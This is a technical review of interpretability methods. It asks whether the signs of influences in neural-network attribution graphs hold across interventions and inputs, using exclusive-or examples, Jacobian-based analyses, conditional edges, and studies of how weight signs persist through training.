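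Slopes often seem to be a good guide to moderate changes, too. The tests of attribution graphs support this, as does *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which changed each input of a transformer by one standard deviation and measured the average effect on its predictions. The effects correlated strongly with gradient-based scores on both linear and nonlinear data, with better agreement on the linear data.

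Even when predicted and measured effects are highly correlated, weak or nearly cancelling edges can have the wrong sign, because the largest effects may dominate the correlation. Averaging over inputs can also hide disagreements on individual inputs. An edge can therefore represent a real cause and still predict the result of a particular experiment poorly, especially an ablation that lets later layers respond.

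*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more precisely, calling an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance for error. In the exclusive-or network with x2 = 0.3, the graph is faithful for changes that keep x1 between 0.7 and 1, where the slope of −1 is exactly right, but not for an ablation, where the slope gives the wrong sign.

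The definition also requires that training prepared the model for the altered states, and it allows a concept's activation to be changed only to values within the observed range or sampled from it. Multiplying a feature by −80, as Mazur and colleagues did in the color experiment, would normally put it outside that range. Such a large change can show that a feature can control the output, but a change within the feature's normal range is better evidence of what the feature does without intervention.

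## Does the sign stay the same from one input to another?

A sign confirmed by an intervention at one input may not hold at another. Gated units and attention can reverse an edge's sign when the input changes. Even in a ReLU network, where direct edges between neurons keep their signs, the sign of a total influence can reverse. A graph computed at one input may therefore be wrong for most others, even if it is correct for that one.

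### Linear regions

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each combination of active and inactive units that can occur. Within a region, each ReLU either always passes on its sum unchanged or always returns zero, so the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The Jacobian is therefore constant within the region, and a graph computed at one input is exact for all of it. The graph correctly predicts the effects of even large changes to the input, as long as the input stays in the region.

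The exclusive-or network has three regions. Both hidden units are inactive when s is below 0, only h1 is active when s is between 0 and 1, and both are active when s is above 1. If x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, only the line x1 + x2 = 1 divides the unit square, cutting it into two triangles. The total influence of x1 on y is +1 in one triangle and −1 in the other.

When an input crosses the boundary at which a unit k switches on, and no other unit switches at the same place, the total influence of x on y changes by

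(influence of x on the sum arriving at k) · (influence of k on y).

For h2 this is 1 · (−2) = −2, which changes the total from +1 to −1. The output does not jump, because h2 starts from zero. In a large network, most crossings probably change a total influence only slightly, because a single unit provides only one of many paths. The sign reverses only if the new path outweighs the sum of all the others.

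An analyst can also compute the distance to the nearest boundary by dividing the size of each unit's summed input by the length of that sum's gradient with respect to the network's inputs, then taking the smallest result. At (0.9, 0.9), the sum arriving at h2 is 0.8 and its gradient is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so the boundary is 0.57 away and the graph stays exact for any shorter change to the input.

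### Exact at a single input

If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling its input doubles its output, and the output equals the Jacobian multiplied by the input, y = J(x) · x. This equation fails for the exclusive-or network at (0.9, 0.9), where J(x) · x is −1.8 but y is 0.2. The difference of 2 comes from the bias of −1 at h2.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed how to write a language model's computation in the same form. The software freezes the attention weights and normalisation denominators, as for an attribution graph, and also the nonlinear part of each activation function. It then computes what Golden calls the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector. The relative error was about one part in a million at 32-bit precision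 and one in a thousand at 16-bit precision, in models from six families with up to 70 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

Reproducing one output exactly is weak evidence about signs, because many different matrices can do it. If the input is (1, 2) and the output is 4, the weights (4, 0), (2, 1) and (−2, 3) all work, but increasing the first input raises the output under the first two and lowers it under the third. In a ReLU network without biases, the matrix is also the true derivative and stays correct throughout a region, so its signs show whether increasing each input raises or lowers the output there. The detached Jacobian of a language model is not the true derivative and does not stay correct throughout a region.

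Freezing part of an activation function can even give a coefficient whose sign is opposite to that of the true slope. For example, SiLU(t) = t · σ(t), and freezing σ(t) leaves a coefficient on t that is always positive. At t = −2, the coefficient is +0.12, which gives the correct output of −0.24. But the true slope there is −0.09, so raising t to −1.9 lowers the output to −0.25.

In a gated neuron, Golden freezes the gate's output and lets only the linear input u vary. In the earlier table, at g = 1 and u = −3, this keeps u's influence (+0.73) but discards the gate's (−2.78), which is larger in magnitude and changes sign when u does.

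Golden makes no claim about nearby inputs. The detached Jacobian changes greatly a short distance from the input, and the software must recompute it for every sequence of tokens. Golden argues that the neighbourhood matters less for language models than for image models, because text consists of separate tokens and no real input lies between two of them. This is reasonable for inputs, but the units inside the model vary continuously, and interventions change those units.

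The maps are more useful for describing a single prediction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden broke each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. A few pairs accounted for most of each matrix, and the strongest often corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" or to plausible next words. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, because reversing both directions in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged.

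Golden also took a map computed for "The Golden Gate" and applied it to unrelated prompts, mixing the result into an intermediate layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This doesn't show that the signs of individual influences carry over from one input to another, because if a few output directions dominate a map, many different inputs will produce an effect in those directions.

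Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), which Golden co-wrote, calls language models "point-wise" linear to distinguish them from piecewise linear ReLU networks. It says the method produces a large collection of linear models, one per input, and so turns a mathematical problem into a data problem. Moon similarly proposes repeating the linearisation at different inputs to get a family of local models. Drawing a single graph from such a collection requires knowing how well the models agree.

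### Two measures of agreement

Let d be the influence of one unit on another at one input. Over a set of inputs, the agreement between signs can be measured by

- majority share = the share of inputs on which d has its more common sign, ignoring inputs where d is zero, and
- consistency ratio = |average of d| / average of |d|.

The majority share runs from 50% to 100%. The consistency ratio runs from 0, when positive and negative influences cancel, to 1, when d never changes sign. If every influence has the same size, a majority share of 75% gives a ratio of 0.5.

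For the exclusive-or network with x1 and x2 spread uniformly over the unit square, s is below 1 on half of the square and above 1 on the other half:

| influence | average | average size | consistency ratio | majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s → h1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| s → h2 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| h2 → y | −2 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| x1 on y, total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The edges not listed also have a ratio of 1. Every direct edge keeps its sign, yet the average total influence of x1 on y is zero. A graph of average total influences would show no connection between x1 and y, although a small change to x1 always moves y by the same amount, up or down. An average near zero can mean that a unit has no influence, or that its influence is strong but changes sign with the context.

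The measures can disagree if the influences vary in size. In Moon's GELU network, the influence of the first input on the first hidden neuron is +0.64 at (0.3, −0.2) and −0.044 at (−2, −2). Over these two inputs the majority share is 50%, the lowest possible, but the consistency ratio is 0.87 because the reversed influence is weak. The majority share is better for predicting the sign at a randomly chosen input, and the ratio is better for judging whether the reversals matter. Recording how often the influence is nonzero is also useful, since an edge that is active on one input in a thousand can have a perfect score on both measures.

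Both scores depend on which inputs are used. If x2 stays at 0.3 while x1 varies from 0 to 1, the total influence of x1 is positive 70% of the time and the ratio is 0.4. If both inputs stay below 0.5, the ratio is 1. Small samples also exaggerate agreement. With ten inputs and signs chosen by coin flips, influences of equal size have an average ratio of about 0.25.

### Global weights between features

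The virtual weights of Ameisen and colleagues keep the same sign on every input because they use only the part of an edge that doesn't change between inputs. However, they also connect features that are never active together, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. For example, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games.

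They corrected for this using data on how often features are active together. Let V be the virtual weight from source s to target t, and let a_s and a_t be their activations. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = V · average of (a_s when t is active, and 0 otherwise).

Because weak activations are often hard to interpret, a second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. Ameisen and colleagues call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

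TWERA = V · average of (a_s · a_t) / average of a_t.

Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated features and kept sensible ones, including a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee.

Both corrections multiply V by a number that is never negative, so they can remove an edge or change its rank but not its sign. They also leave out the route through attention, whose contribution varies between prompts. In the earlier example with a two-dimensional stream, attention made the full edge positive on one prompt but not on the other, while ERA and TWERA would give a negative edge on both.

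Ameisen and colleagues say that TWERA handles inhibition poorly. An invented example shows why. Suppose the source has an activation of 2 on 10% of tokens and is otherwise 0:

| relation | V | target when the source is active | target on other tokens | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| activation | +1 | 3 | 0 | +2 |
| partial inhibition | −0.5 | 1 | 2 on a further 20% | −0.2 |
| complete inhibition | −5 | 0 | 2 on a further 20% | 0 |
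| interference | −5 | 0 | 2 on a further 20% | 0 |

The last two rows have identical weights and activations but differ in what the target would do without the source. The source contributes −5 · 2 = −10 to the target's total input. If that total is −7, removing the source would raise it to +3 and probably switch the target on, so the source is inhibiting the target. If the total is −14, removing the source would raise it only to −4 and the target would stay off, so the weight makes no difference. An analyst could check this for every strongly negative weight by recording the target's total input as well as its activation.

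Another weakness of TWERA is that some extremely small virtual weights get high values because the two features are so often active together. The sign of such an edge depends on a dot product very close to zero, so a slightly different transcoder might reverse it. *Circuit Insights* (2025) criticizes TWERA as less reliable for weight-based analysis because it can diverge from the transcoder's weights and depends on the dataset. Some dependence on data is unavoidable, because measuring how consistent an influence is requires a set of inputs, but it becomes a problem if readers take the resulting graph for a property of the network alone.

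Restricting the inputs to one task worked better. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers activate features for combinations such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which activate features for sums ending in 5. A similar selection in their smaller research model left 2,931 features. With uncorrected weights, the graph can also keep inhibitory edges between features active on different sums.

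### Averaging derivatives over contexts

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic took averages of the derivatives themselves. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an internal activation tends to make a model produce. For each layer ℓ, the method computes

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average covers positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives a direction in layer ℓ for each word or part of a word in the vocabulary. Increasing the activation along that direction raises the word's logit on average, if we ignore the final normalisation. The result is a signed graph of total influences from directions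 to words.

The paper averages derivatives across contexts to separate a general tendency from the use of a concept on one prompt. This discards what varies between contexts, so the method would assign zero to an influence like that of x1 on y. Recording each derivative's average absolute value alongside its signed average would distinguish such an influence from no influence.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. The lens listed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. Readings from roughly the first third of the model were mostly uninterpretable, possibly because early activations pass through more layers where their effects can depend on context, so more of the influence cancels.

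*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the lens useful but describes the average Jacobian as a crude approximation that will find noisy directions. The reviewer expects concepts that many circuits use to have a shared direction, but a concept that passes between only two circuits may have its own. An average would tend to favour the shared directions. The review also reports that the lens seems to work well with only ten prompts of 128 tokens. If so, its strongest influences probably aren't the remainder after large positive and negative values nearly cancel, because that remainder would vary from one small sample to another.

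### The same heads under different instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested more directly whether influences change with context. Their prompts state which of the edges A → B, B → C and A → C are present in a small graph. They instruct the model to answer either whether the path from A through B to C is complete or whether the direct edge from A to C exists. They compare the two instructions on the same graphs, using those for which the correct answers differ.

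In each of five open models, Mohapatra and Bassett selected three attention heads, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. They shifted each head's output up and down by two standard deviations along a fixed direction and measured the response at each later site, also along a fixed direction:

influence = (response to the upward shift − response to the downward shift) / 4.

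The 4 is the distance between the two shifts, measured in standard deviations. Everything between the sites can change in response, so this is a total influence. It is measured with moderate changes instead of a derivative. Both instructions use the same directions, so a reversed sign cannot come from reversing a node's direction.

In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, one of the three influences of H1 changed sign:

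| influence of H1 on | path instruction | direct edge instruction |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | +0.0010 |
| H3 | +0.0107 | +0.0238 |
| later residual stream | +0.0446 | +0.0346 |

The influence on H2 is about one-fourteenth as strong under the second instruction, and each value averages only 32 prompts. This is good evidence that the inhibition nearly disappears, but much weaker evidence that it turns into activation. The influence on H3 more than doubles without changing sign.

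For four of the models, Mohapatra and Bassett also treated the six influences as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors for the two instructions. They compared this angle with the rotation of a second vector, which recorded how much each site mattered for the answer. The influence vector rotated more in all four models, with a difference of 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B and 0.8 degrees in Falcon-H1-7B. But the later residual site accounted for at least 97.8% of the second vector's squared length, so that vector could rotate only a little. With that site excluded, the influence vector rotated less than the second vector in Gemma-2-9B and Falcon-H1-7B. Rotation doesn't require a change of sign, since two vectors with only positive entries can be almost 90 degrees apart.

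The instruction could affect the influences only because the prompts contain different words. To rule this out, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the task inside Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference in early activations between two simpler instructions, one to report the first fact and one to report the second. Adding or subtracting this difference switched the model to the other task on all 512 prompts where the two tasks had different answers. Random changes never altered the answer. After the switch, the six influences moved towards their usual values under the other instruction, reducing the squared distance to those values by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen. The influences therefore depend on an internal state that researchers can identify and control.

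Mohapatra and Bassett's study shows how influences between H2 and H3 change, but these heads contribute little to the final answer, and most of the computation that determines it happens elsewhere in the model. Restoring either head to its output from before the switch recovered at most 1.6% of the change the switch caused in the logit margin.

They also tested whether an average over contexts is good enough for prediction. For each prompt, they estimated one linear map from changes in H2 to changes in H3 before the switch and another after it. They then replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt that differed in one fact, and predicted the effect on H3. Using the current task's map instead of the average of the two reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. Two maps can differ in strength without differing in sign, so even the large improvement in Gemma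 is not evidence that any influence reversed sign.

A last experiment used versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on graph tasks. The models had to decide whether two edges were both present, so each edge mattered only if the other was there. The same change to H2 affected H3 more when the fact it represented mattered, with a mean squared response 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. H3 still responded when the fact was irrelevant, which it would not have done if it had computed a perfect "and".

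### Local graphs or conditional edges

When a sign changes between inputs, one option is to treat each graph as valid only for its own input or region. Golden uses the detached Jacobian this way, which requires no assumptions about other inputs. But the analyst then needs a separate graph for each input, and cannot use a graph from a past input to predict anything about a new one.

Alternatively, we can treat the change of sign as part of the mechanism. The exclusive-or network could not work if x1 always had the same effect on y. Away from the boundary, the total influence of x1 on y is positive at every input in the square where h2 is inactive and negative at every input where h2 is active. Splitting the inputs by whether h2 is active raises the consistency ratio from 0 overall to 1 in each group.

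Geneticists have long studied epistasis, in which the effect of one gene variant depends on another. Arcadia Science reports that averaging a network's Jacobian over all test inputs recovered the separate effects of genes in simulated data. To find interactions between two genes, the researchers averaged the Jacobian over the possible combinations of their variants. For exclusive-or with binary inputs, the effect of x1 is +1 when x2 is 0 and −1 when x2 is 1. The average effect is 0, but the interaction is −2, which captures the dependence on x2 that averaging removes.

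Lynch (2023), in *State-dependent regulatory networks via sheaves*, proposed a graph with conditional edges for interacting biological species, where A may promote B at some population levels and suppress it at others. Each edge is assigned to regions of the space of possible states, whereas an ordinary diagram either includes the edge or omits it. An edge exists in a region only if the relationship is consistent throughout that region. A sheaf is a mathematical structure for this kind of information, in which an edge that holds in a region also holds in every smaller region inside it, and edges that agree where their regions overlap join into one edge over the combined region.

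In the exclusive-or network, the edge for the total influence of x1 on y would be positive where s is between 0 and 1 and negative where s is above 1, so no edge from x1 to y would hold over the whole square. The edge from x1 to s would hold everywhere, making it a global section in mathematical terms. A reader who replied to Lynch compared such edges to iron laws of the system. The reader also pointed out that a missing edge becomes more informative, because it means that no consistent relationship exists in the region, whereas in an ordinary diagram it may only mean that nobody has found one.

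In a short note, Lynch suggests that an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, might determine where each edge holds, but gives no algorithm. Small ReLU networks would be a natural place to try this, because they have finitely many regions, each with a constant Jacobian. For gated units, the condition is already known, since the gate's influence has the same sign as u unless g is very negative. A diagram could show this with an arrow from u to the edge between g and h.

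If the sign of an influence depends on which of k units are active, describing it may need up to 2^k conditions, or about a million for 20 units. An analyst can also make every sign consistent by choosing regions so small that each contains one input, but this again produces a separate local graph for each input. Conditions are useful only if there are few of them and they correctly predict signs on inputs that weren't used to find them.

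Some apparent changes of sign may be a reason to choose different nodes instead of making the edges conditional. If a unit plays several unrelated roles, splitting it into separate features could give each feature a stable sign.

Mohapatra and Bassett provide some support for conditional edges, because their internal switch changed the influences in a predictable direction. But they estimated each map on the same prompt they made the prediction for, and they regard prediction on new prompts as a central open question. Conditions also have to improve predictions enough to justify the extra complexity, and in Qwen the averaged map was almost as accurate as the map for the current task.

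## How much of a network's function can be read from signs alone?

The signs in a graph can prove that a network does not compute certain functions, but they seldom identify the one it does compute, because networks with the same signs can behave differently. Networks can also behave identically despite having different signs. There is evidence that most weights keep the random sign they had before training. If so, a single sign may reveal little about what the network learned.

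### What signs can rule out

*Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (Sontag, 2025) gives a theorem about dynamical systems whose influences never change sign. Suppose every directed path from an input to an output is positive, including paths that go around a loop. If the system starts at a steady state and the input only rises, the output never falls. So if the output rises and then falls in response to such an input, the system must contain a negative feedback loop, two paths of opposite sign from the input to the output, or both.

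Biologists can use the theorem to reject a proposed mechanism without measuring any interaction strengths. Sontag describes a published diagram of stress response in the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. In the diagram, a regulatory protein acts on the gene icl1 by two routes, both positive, and there are no loops. When experimenters gradually removed oxygen over three days, the protein's activity rose steadily but icl1 expression changed direction partway, so the diagram must be wrong or incomplete.

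A feedforward network has no loops, so only the part about opposing paths applies to it, and that part follows from the chain rule. Exclusive-or requires x1 to raise y at some inputs and lower it at others, so any network with fixed edge signs that computes it must have at least one positive and one negative path from x1 to y. One can infer this from the four outputs without knowing the weights.

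The theorem fails if edges can change sign, and a single GELU neuron is enough to show it. The function

y = −8.9 · GELU(s − 2.08) − 0.35, with s = x1 + x2,

matches exclusive-or to within 0.02 on the four binary inputs, although only one path leads from x1 to y. The weights on this path suggest that x1 inhibits y. But when s is below about 1.33, the neuron is on the part of its curve that slopes downward, so x1 raises y. Reversed GELU edges are weak relative to their weights, but here a large output weight makes up for it.

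For trained networks, whose weights are known, the theorem is most useful for checking simplified graphs. Suppose a published circuit has only activating paths from a feature to an output, but strengthening the feature first raises the output and then lowers it. Then either the circuit omits an opposing path or one of its edges changes sign.

If all the paths are positive, the signs rule out most functions. There are 16 functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, and only six never fall when an input rises: the two constants, each input alone, "and", and "or". With four inputs, 168 of 65,536 functions remain, and with five, 7,581 of about 4.3 billion. But if every input has paths of both signs to the output, as in the exclusive-or network, the theorem rules out no functions.

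### One graph, many functions

In the exclusive-or network, changing the weight from h2 to y leaves the signed graph the same as long as the weight stays negative, but it changes what the network computes:

| weight from h2 to y | y at s = 0 | y at s = 1 | y at s = 2 | behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | exclusive-or |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | or |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | rises throughout |

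Someone who saw the graph alone could not tell whether raising x1 ever lowers y.

Sontag gives an example in which the strengths decide the direction of the response from start to finish. A quantity x1 drives up both x2 and x3, and x3 promotes the growth of x4 while x2 suppresses it. If k3 and k2 are the strengths of these last two effects, then

x4(t) = exp((k3 − k2) · x1 · t² / 2).

Doubling x1 raises x4 if k3 is larger than k2 and lowers it if k3 is smaller. If x1 suppressed x2 instead of raising it, both paths would be positive, and increasing x1 would raise x4 for any positive values of k2 and k3.

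Even when all the paths have the same sign, signs determine only the direction of the response. A sigmoid neuron with weights of +10 from two binary inputs computes OR if its bias is −5 and AND if its bias is −15, in both cases to within 0.01. A signed graph does not record biases, so the two neurons have the same graph.

### One function, many graphs

Conversely, networks with different signed graphs can compute the same function, as the two exclusive-or networks in the first section do. Redrawing the same computation with different nodes can also change the signs, even if the weights stay the same.

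Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, use a particularly drastic way of redrawing. It turns any ReLU network into a difference g − h, where g and h never fall when an input rises. Every quantity in the network becomes a difference p − n. A positive weight multiplies both parts. A negative weight swaps them, so that it adds to n what it would have subtracted from p. For the ReLU itself, the method uses the identity

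ReLU(p − n) = max(p, n) − n.

The larger of p and n can only rise when either of them rises, so no negative edge is needed until the final subtraction. For the exclusive-or network with non-negative inputs, the steps are:

| quantity | p | n |
|---|---|---|
| s | s | 0 |
| h1 = ReLU(s) | s | 0 |
| h2 = ReLU(s − 1) | max(s, 1) | 1 |
| y = h1 − 2·h2 | s + 2 | 2·max(s, 1) |

So g = s + 2 and h = 2·max(s, 1), and g − h is 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2.

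Applied to an image classifier with millions of negative weights, the same procedure would also leave inhibition only at the last step. The number and position of inhibitory edges are therefore not properties of the function. Sontag notes that something similar is often possible for systems that change over time, though it roughly doubles the number of variables. But redrawing the graph cannot remove the conflict. In the new graph, x1 still has a positive path to y through g and a negative path through h, as the theorem requires.

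The amounts of activation and inhibition are not fixed either. Adding 5s to both g and h leaves y unchanged, but at s = 0.4 it raises the slope of g from 1 to 6 and the slope of h from 0 to 5. Zimmermann and Loho rely on a similar freedom. Nothing cancels inside the two streams, so their values can grow very large in a deep network, and the software shifts both by the same amount to keep them manageable.

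Zimmermann and Loho used the split to make heat maps of the pixels that mattered to two image classifiers. For VGG16, the best split method placed the highest-scoring pixel on the object in 93.8% of images, compared with 88.7% for the best existing method. An older method did slightly better on a test that alters the most relevant pixels first. The maps are useful, but they don't show that VGG16 computes two separate streams, especially since Zimmermann and Loho also adjusted the gradients to keep them from growing too large. The streams are real parts of a network only if it was built with them. Zimmermann and Loho also trained small networks on handwritten digits, each built as the difference of two streams, g and h. When h was given an inverted image, g responded to the strokes that were present and h to those that were missing.

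Graphs can also differ because the orientation of some nodes is arbitrary. If a unit is a direction in activation space, "a inhibits b" may only reflect which end of the direction someone labelled positive.

### Many explanations of one network

Even with the nodes and weights fixed, researchers have to decide which connections to include in an explanation and what each unit represents. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit one small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then ran every possible subnetwork on its own. Of these, 85 computed exclusive-or perfectly, and each had, on average, about 536 assignments of logic gates to neurons that were consistent with its activations. They also looked for neurons that could implement the steps of two candidate algorithms.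 They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, in which interventions on the algorithm and on the network gave the same results.

Knowing the signs of the weights would probably not narrow down the possible interpretations much. A neuron with two activating inputs can't compute exclusive-or by itself, but Méloux and colleagues already exclude that reading because they accept only gates that fit a neuron's measured activations. Several readings usually fit the same signs. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, h1 is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four binary inputs. Counting anything above 0.5 as "on" makes it an "or" gate, and counting anything above 1.5 makes it an "and" gate. The rest of this network rules out the second reading, because y could not be computed if h1 and h2 were both "and" gates. Larger networks allow more interpretations, and the median number found rose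 from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

Training a network on more tasks at once lowered the count, up to about four tasks, so networks that must use their neurons more efficiently may be less ambiguous. The test is also lenient, because a subnetwork that works when everything else is deleted may not be the one the full network relies on. Many of the 85 may differ only in redundant connections. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They also point out that several valid explanations are acceptable if the goal is to predict or control the network. For a signed graph, the ambiguity comes from pruning and labelling, because each weight in the complete graph of a given ReLU network has exactly one sign.

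### Networks made only of signs

Although signs leave much open, a network can work surprisingly well with nothing else. Frankle and Carbin found that they could train a network, remove most of its smaller weights, return the rest to their starting values, and successfully train the much smaller network that remained. That network trained poorly from new random starting values. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They drew new values at random, shuffled the old ones, or set every weight in a layer to the same size. All three versions trained better when each weight kept its original sign. With the signs kept, weights of equal size trained about as well as the original values.

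They then skipped training the weights altogether. In a network with random signs and equal sizes in each layer, they only chose which connections to keep, either by a simple rule based on a trained copy or by optimising the choice. The table shows the accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10):

| network | connections chosen by rule | connections chosen by optimisation | trained weights |
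|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 37.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Apart from one scale per layer, these networks are signed graphs, since each connection is positive, negative or absent. A signed graph can therefore contain almost everything a small classifier needs if the weights are equal in size. In an ordinary trained network the weights differ in size, and ignoring this can turn exclusive-or into "or". The result is also not evidence for any particular sign, because the signs were random and the optimisation only selected among them.

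It is less clear how much starting signs matter in larger networks. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues that transferring signs to a newly initialised network was ineffective, and proposes a modified procedure to address this.

### Signs that training leaves alone

*Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) examined ordinary trained networks: a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and two image classifiers. The signs of their weights looked like coin flips. Knowing eight signs in a 3 × 3 block of a weight matrix barely helped to predict the ninth. The sizes of the weights had much more structure.

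The randomness seems to come from initialization. When Sakai and Ichikawa trained a 12-layer transformer for 5,000 steps, the share of weights whose sign differed from its starting value stayed well below the 50% that would result if training had randomised the signs again. They explain this by the small size of training steps. A weight can change sign only by passing close to zero, and one that has moved away from zero seldom returns. If h is the probability that a weight ever gets close to zero, and g limits the probability that it comes back after leaving, then

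probability of at least k sign changes ≤ h · g^(k−1),

plus a small term for unusually large steps. The formula counts only changes from clearly positive to clearly negative or the reverse. With h = 0.2 and g = 0.1, at most 20% of weights would change sign once or more, and at most 2% twice or more.

Sakai and Ichikawa also report that both h and g fall as models grow from 31 million to 12.9 billion parameters, but those runs lasted only 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0003. If the steps pushed a weight in random directions, it would typically move by about 0.01, while the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, so most signs would survive such a short run anyway. Full training runs for large language models are far longer. The signs in finished models look random, but that doesn't show how many weights kept their original sign, because random signs would still look random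 after random changes.

In another experiment, Sakai and Ichikawa gave a small language model an arbitrary but regular pattern of starting signs and discouraged the weights from approaching zero. The average share of weights changing sign fell to about one in a thousand per step. That rate still allows an average of 12 changes per weight over 12,000 steps, so it doesn't prove that the pattern survived. The final sign matrix is better evidence, because it kept much of the pattern's regularity. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only about one point, so the model learned nearly as well with signs that had nothing to do with its task.

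A weight's sign can be an accident of initialization and still correctly describe an influence. If the weight from a to b is negative and b is an active ReLU neuron, raising a lowers b, whatever the history of the weight. But if the sign is accidental, it is doubtful that the network learned to use a as evidence against b. For example, if the task requires x to raise y, and a neuron starts with a negative weight to y that never changes sign, training can meet the requirement by making x inhibit the neuron. Another run might start with a positive weight and end up with two activating edges. Both edges would have different signs in the two runs, but the path from x to y would be positive in each, so path signs are better evidence of what the task required.

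### Selection by size

A graph can also be meaningful even if its signs look random, provided training strengthens useful connections and weakens harmful ones. Suppose a unit's incoming weights all start at the same size and half of them have a useful sign. If training triples the useful weights and shrinks the others to a third of their size, no sign changes, so the signs look as random as before. But 90% of the total absolute weight now has a useful sign.

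The experiments in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* support this idea, because choosing which connections to keep in a network with random signs worked nearly as well as training its weights. Zhou and colleagues describe this kind of selection as a form of training. The greater structure in the sizes of weights is also consistent with it. Selection could also explain why Wendin and colleagues found a frustration of about 0.4 in trained image classifiers, compared with nearly 0.5 in untrained ones. If a division into two camps agrees with half of the edges, making those edges 1.5 times as strong as the others on average lowers its frustration from 0.5 to 0.4 without changing any signs.

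A minority of weights change sign during training, and those changes may matter a great deal in sparse networks, which have few connections. In *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding* (2024), Gadhikar and Burkholz compared two ways of gradually removing connections. One resets the remaining weights to their starting values after each round, and the other keeps their trained values. The second method worked better, apparently because it can change signs early and keep the corrections. For a network with a single hidden neuron, they proved that it succeeds in more cases because it can escape a bad combination of starting signs. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) found that a method designed to make sign changes easier improved the training of networks that are sparse from the start.

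The timing of sign changes suggests why sparse networks have difficulty. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) studied training that alternates between sparse phases and dense phases, where all connections are available. Most of the weights that survived had a stable sign by the end of warmup, the opening stage of training, and later corrections happened mainly in dense phases. A dense network can compensate for a weight with the wrong sign by shrinking it and strengthening another, but a sparse network may have no other suitable connection. A single sign is therefore probably more informative in a sparse network than in a dense one.

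In a dense network, the strongest edges are the best candidates for meaningful signs. Such signs exist, as the clear patterns of positive and negative weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors show. Sakai and Ichikawa's tests could easily miss them because the tests treated weak and strong weights alike and covered only the largest matrices in each model. Repeating the tests on only the strongest 1% of weights would show whether the signs of those weights have a pattern. If they also looked random, that would be evidence against interpreting individual signs, but not against interpreting the signs of whole paths.
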